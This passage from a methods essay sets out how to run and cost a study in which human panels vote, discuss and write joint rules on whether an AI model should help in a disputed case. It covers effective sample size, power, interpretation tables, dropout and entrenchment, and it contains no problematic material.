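Everyone then votes again in private. The discussion groups learn only after this vote that they must also write a joint rule, because members who had already written one might repeat its verdict on their ballots. Finally, each member privately says whether the joint rule is right, tolerable or wrong.

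### Why 48 people who talked are not 48 separate voices

The effective-number formula measures how much independence the 48 people in the discussion arm lose by talking. Its denominator uses the size of each group, and r is the correlation between second verdicts within a group.

| How the 48 people talk | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 groups of 4 | 37 | 25 |
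| 4 groups of 12 | 23 | 11 |
| 1 group of 48 | 8 | 3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 12 small groups are worth about 25 independent people, so this arm needs twice as many people as the others. A single large meeting would be worth about three. The correlation may be lower in a large meeting, where most members never address one another, but the organizer couldn't measure it with only one group. They also couldn't tell whether a good argument or one persuasive speaker had swayed the meeting. With 12 groups, they can see whether the same change happens in group after group.

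Small groups have fewer arguments, but the written reasons help make up for this. In the reef study, groups of 5–9 were on average as accurate as all 58 participants pooled.

Even so, one case is not enough to detect a moderate effect. If 14% of the retest arm changed sides, nearly half of another arm would have to change sides for the organizer to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. With ten cases, about 28% would be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between the same person's changes on different cases. The organizer could also rotate people through the arms, so that everyone discusses some cases.

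### Reading the results

The retest arm provides the baseline. The table shows what different patterns in the private revote would suggest.

| Private revote | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four arms change about equally | Drift or second thoughts account for the change |
| The count arm moves toward helping, and the discussion arm moves no further | The majority's influence is enough to explain the change |
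| The reasons and discussion arms both move toward refusal | People responded to reasons, since the majority favored helping |
| Only the discussion arm changes | Members answered one another's doubts or put pressure on one another |
| Members of each group converge, but the groups end far apart | The outcome depended on who was in the group |

These explanations need further checks. If people move toward refusal after reading reasons, the reasons against helping may just be shorter or better written. If verdicts change only in the discussion arm, the organizer can compare groups by their starting positions, because pressure from a majority should move the 3–1 groups toward helping more than the evenly split ones.

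The written explanations can also help, but the organizer needs to sort them carefully. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an older model, classify their participants' explanations of moral judgments. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with experts' labels was 0.73 for reasoning about harm but only 0.59 for moral conviction, the most common category. A newer model might do better, but the organizer should still have people check a sample.

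The joint rules may conflict with the private votes. Suppose 10 of the 12 groups write that the assistant should help, but the 48 members split 25–23 in the private revote. If 45 of the 48 call their group's rule right or tolerable, they have accepted a rule that many of them don't think is best. If 20 call it wrong, the groups' agreement came mostly from politeness, fatigue or majority rule within the group. In that case, the rule-writer should treat the case as still split and enter both results in the register.

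### What it costs

Wintle's groups spent about 15 minutes per claim on private work and another 15 on discussion. At that pace, the design would take roughly 72 hours of panelists' time for one case:

| Activity | People | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict and reasons | 120 | 15 | 30 |
| Second verdict in the retest and count arms | 48 | 5 | 4 |
| Reading reasons and voting again | 24 | 15 | 6 |
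| Reading, talking and voting again | 48 | 30 | 24 |
| Joint rule and private response | 48 | 10 | 8 |

Polling the same people once would take 30 hours. Moral discussions may well need more than 15 minutes, and each extra half hour of discussion would add 24 hours to the total.

Dropout matters more for discussion than for polling. Schaekermann's workers earned about $6 an hour for four stages of about 15 minutes each, starting an hour apart. Only 78% finished, and the researchers had to discard 26% of their groups. In the reef study, which took five weeks by email, 24% withdrew. If each panelist has a 78% chance of returning, a four-person group formed in advance will return in full only 37% of the time. The organizer should therefore recruit about 155 people to end up with 120, and assign them to discussion or comparison groups only once they have arrived for the second session. This also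 keeps the two sets of groups from differing in willingness to attend.

Experts are harder to schedule. Before building PolicyPad, Feng and colleagues observed 19 workshops in which OpenAI and outside researchers worked with nine mental health experts on rules for OpenAI's models. The workshops lasted 60–90 minutes each and ran over 15 weeks. Full attendance would have taken 171 to 257 hours of the experts' time, but some experts missed sessions because of scheduling conflicts.

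Discussion can't cover a large set of cases. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15–20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and Wintle's groups covered 25 in two days. At the rate of Wintle's groups, a panel would need 80 days to discuss 1,000 cases. If an initial poll showed that 50 of them were badly split, the panel could discuss those in four days.

### Do private first verdicts entrench people?

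Someone who has written down a verdict and defended it may be reluctant to change it. The reef study gives some support for this, since participants seemed to anchor on their first estimates and typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses. If a first vote makes people stubborn, the revote will understate what discussion could have achieved.

But people do change verdicts they have already recorded. Wintle's participants revised 60% of their predictions. The Buenos Aires audience rated the moral cases before talking, and many of the extreme ratings still changed. Some reluctance to revise is welcome, because it makes people less likely to follow a majority that has given them no argument. Panelists also don't know each other's first answers, so they can change their minds without embarrassment.

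Writing reasons may entrench panelists more than giving a number does, because repeating their view can strengthen it. To counter this, panelists in this design also give the best reason for the other side.

An organizer can test for entrenchment by adding discussion groups that skip the first verdict. If their final votes differ markedly from those of the other groups, recording a verdict before discussion affected the outcome. The organizer would not know these people's starting positions, so could not balance their groups by opinion, but with random assignment their initial split was probably close to everyone else's.
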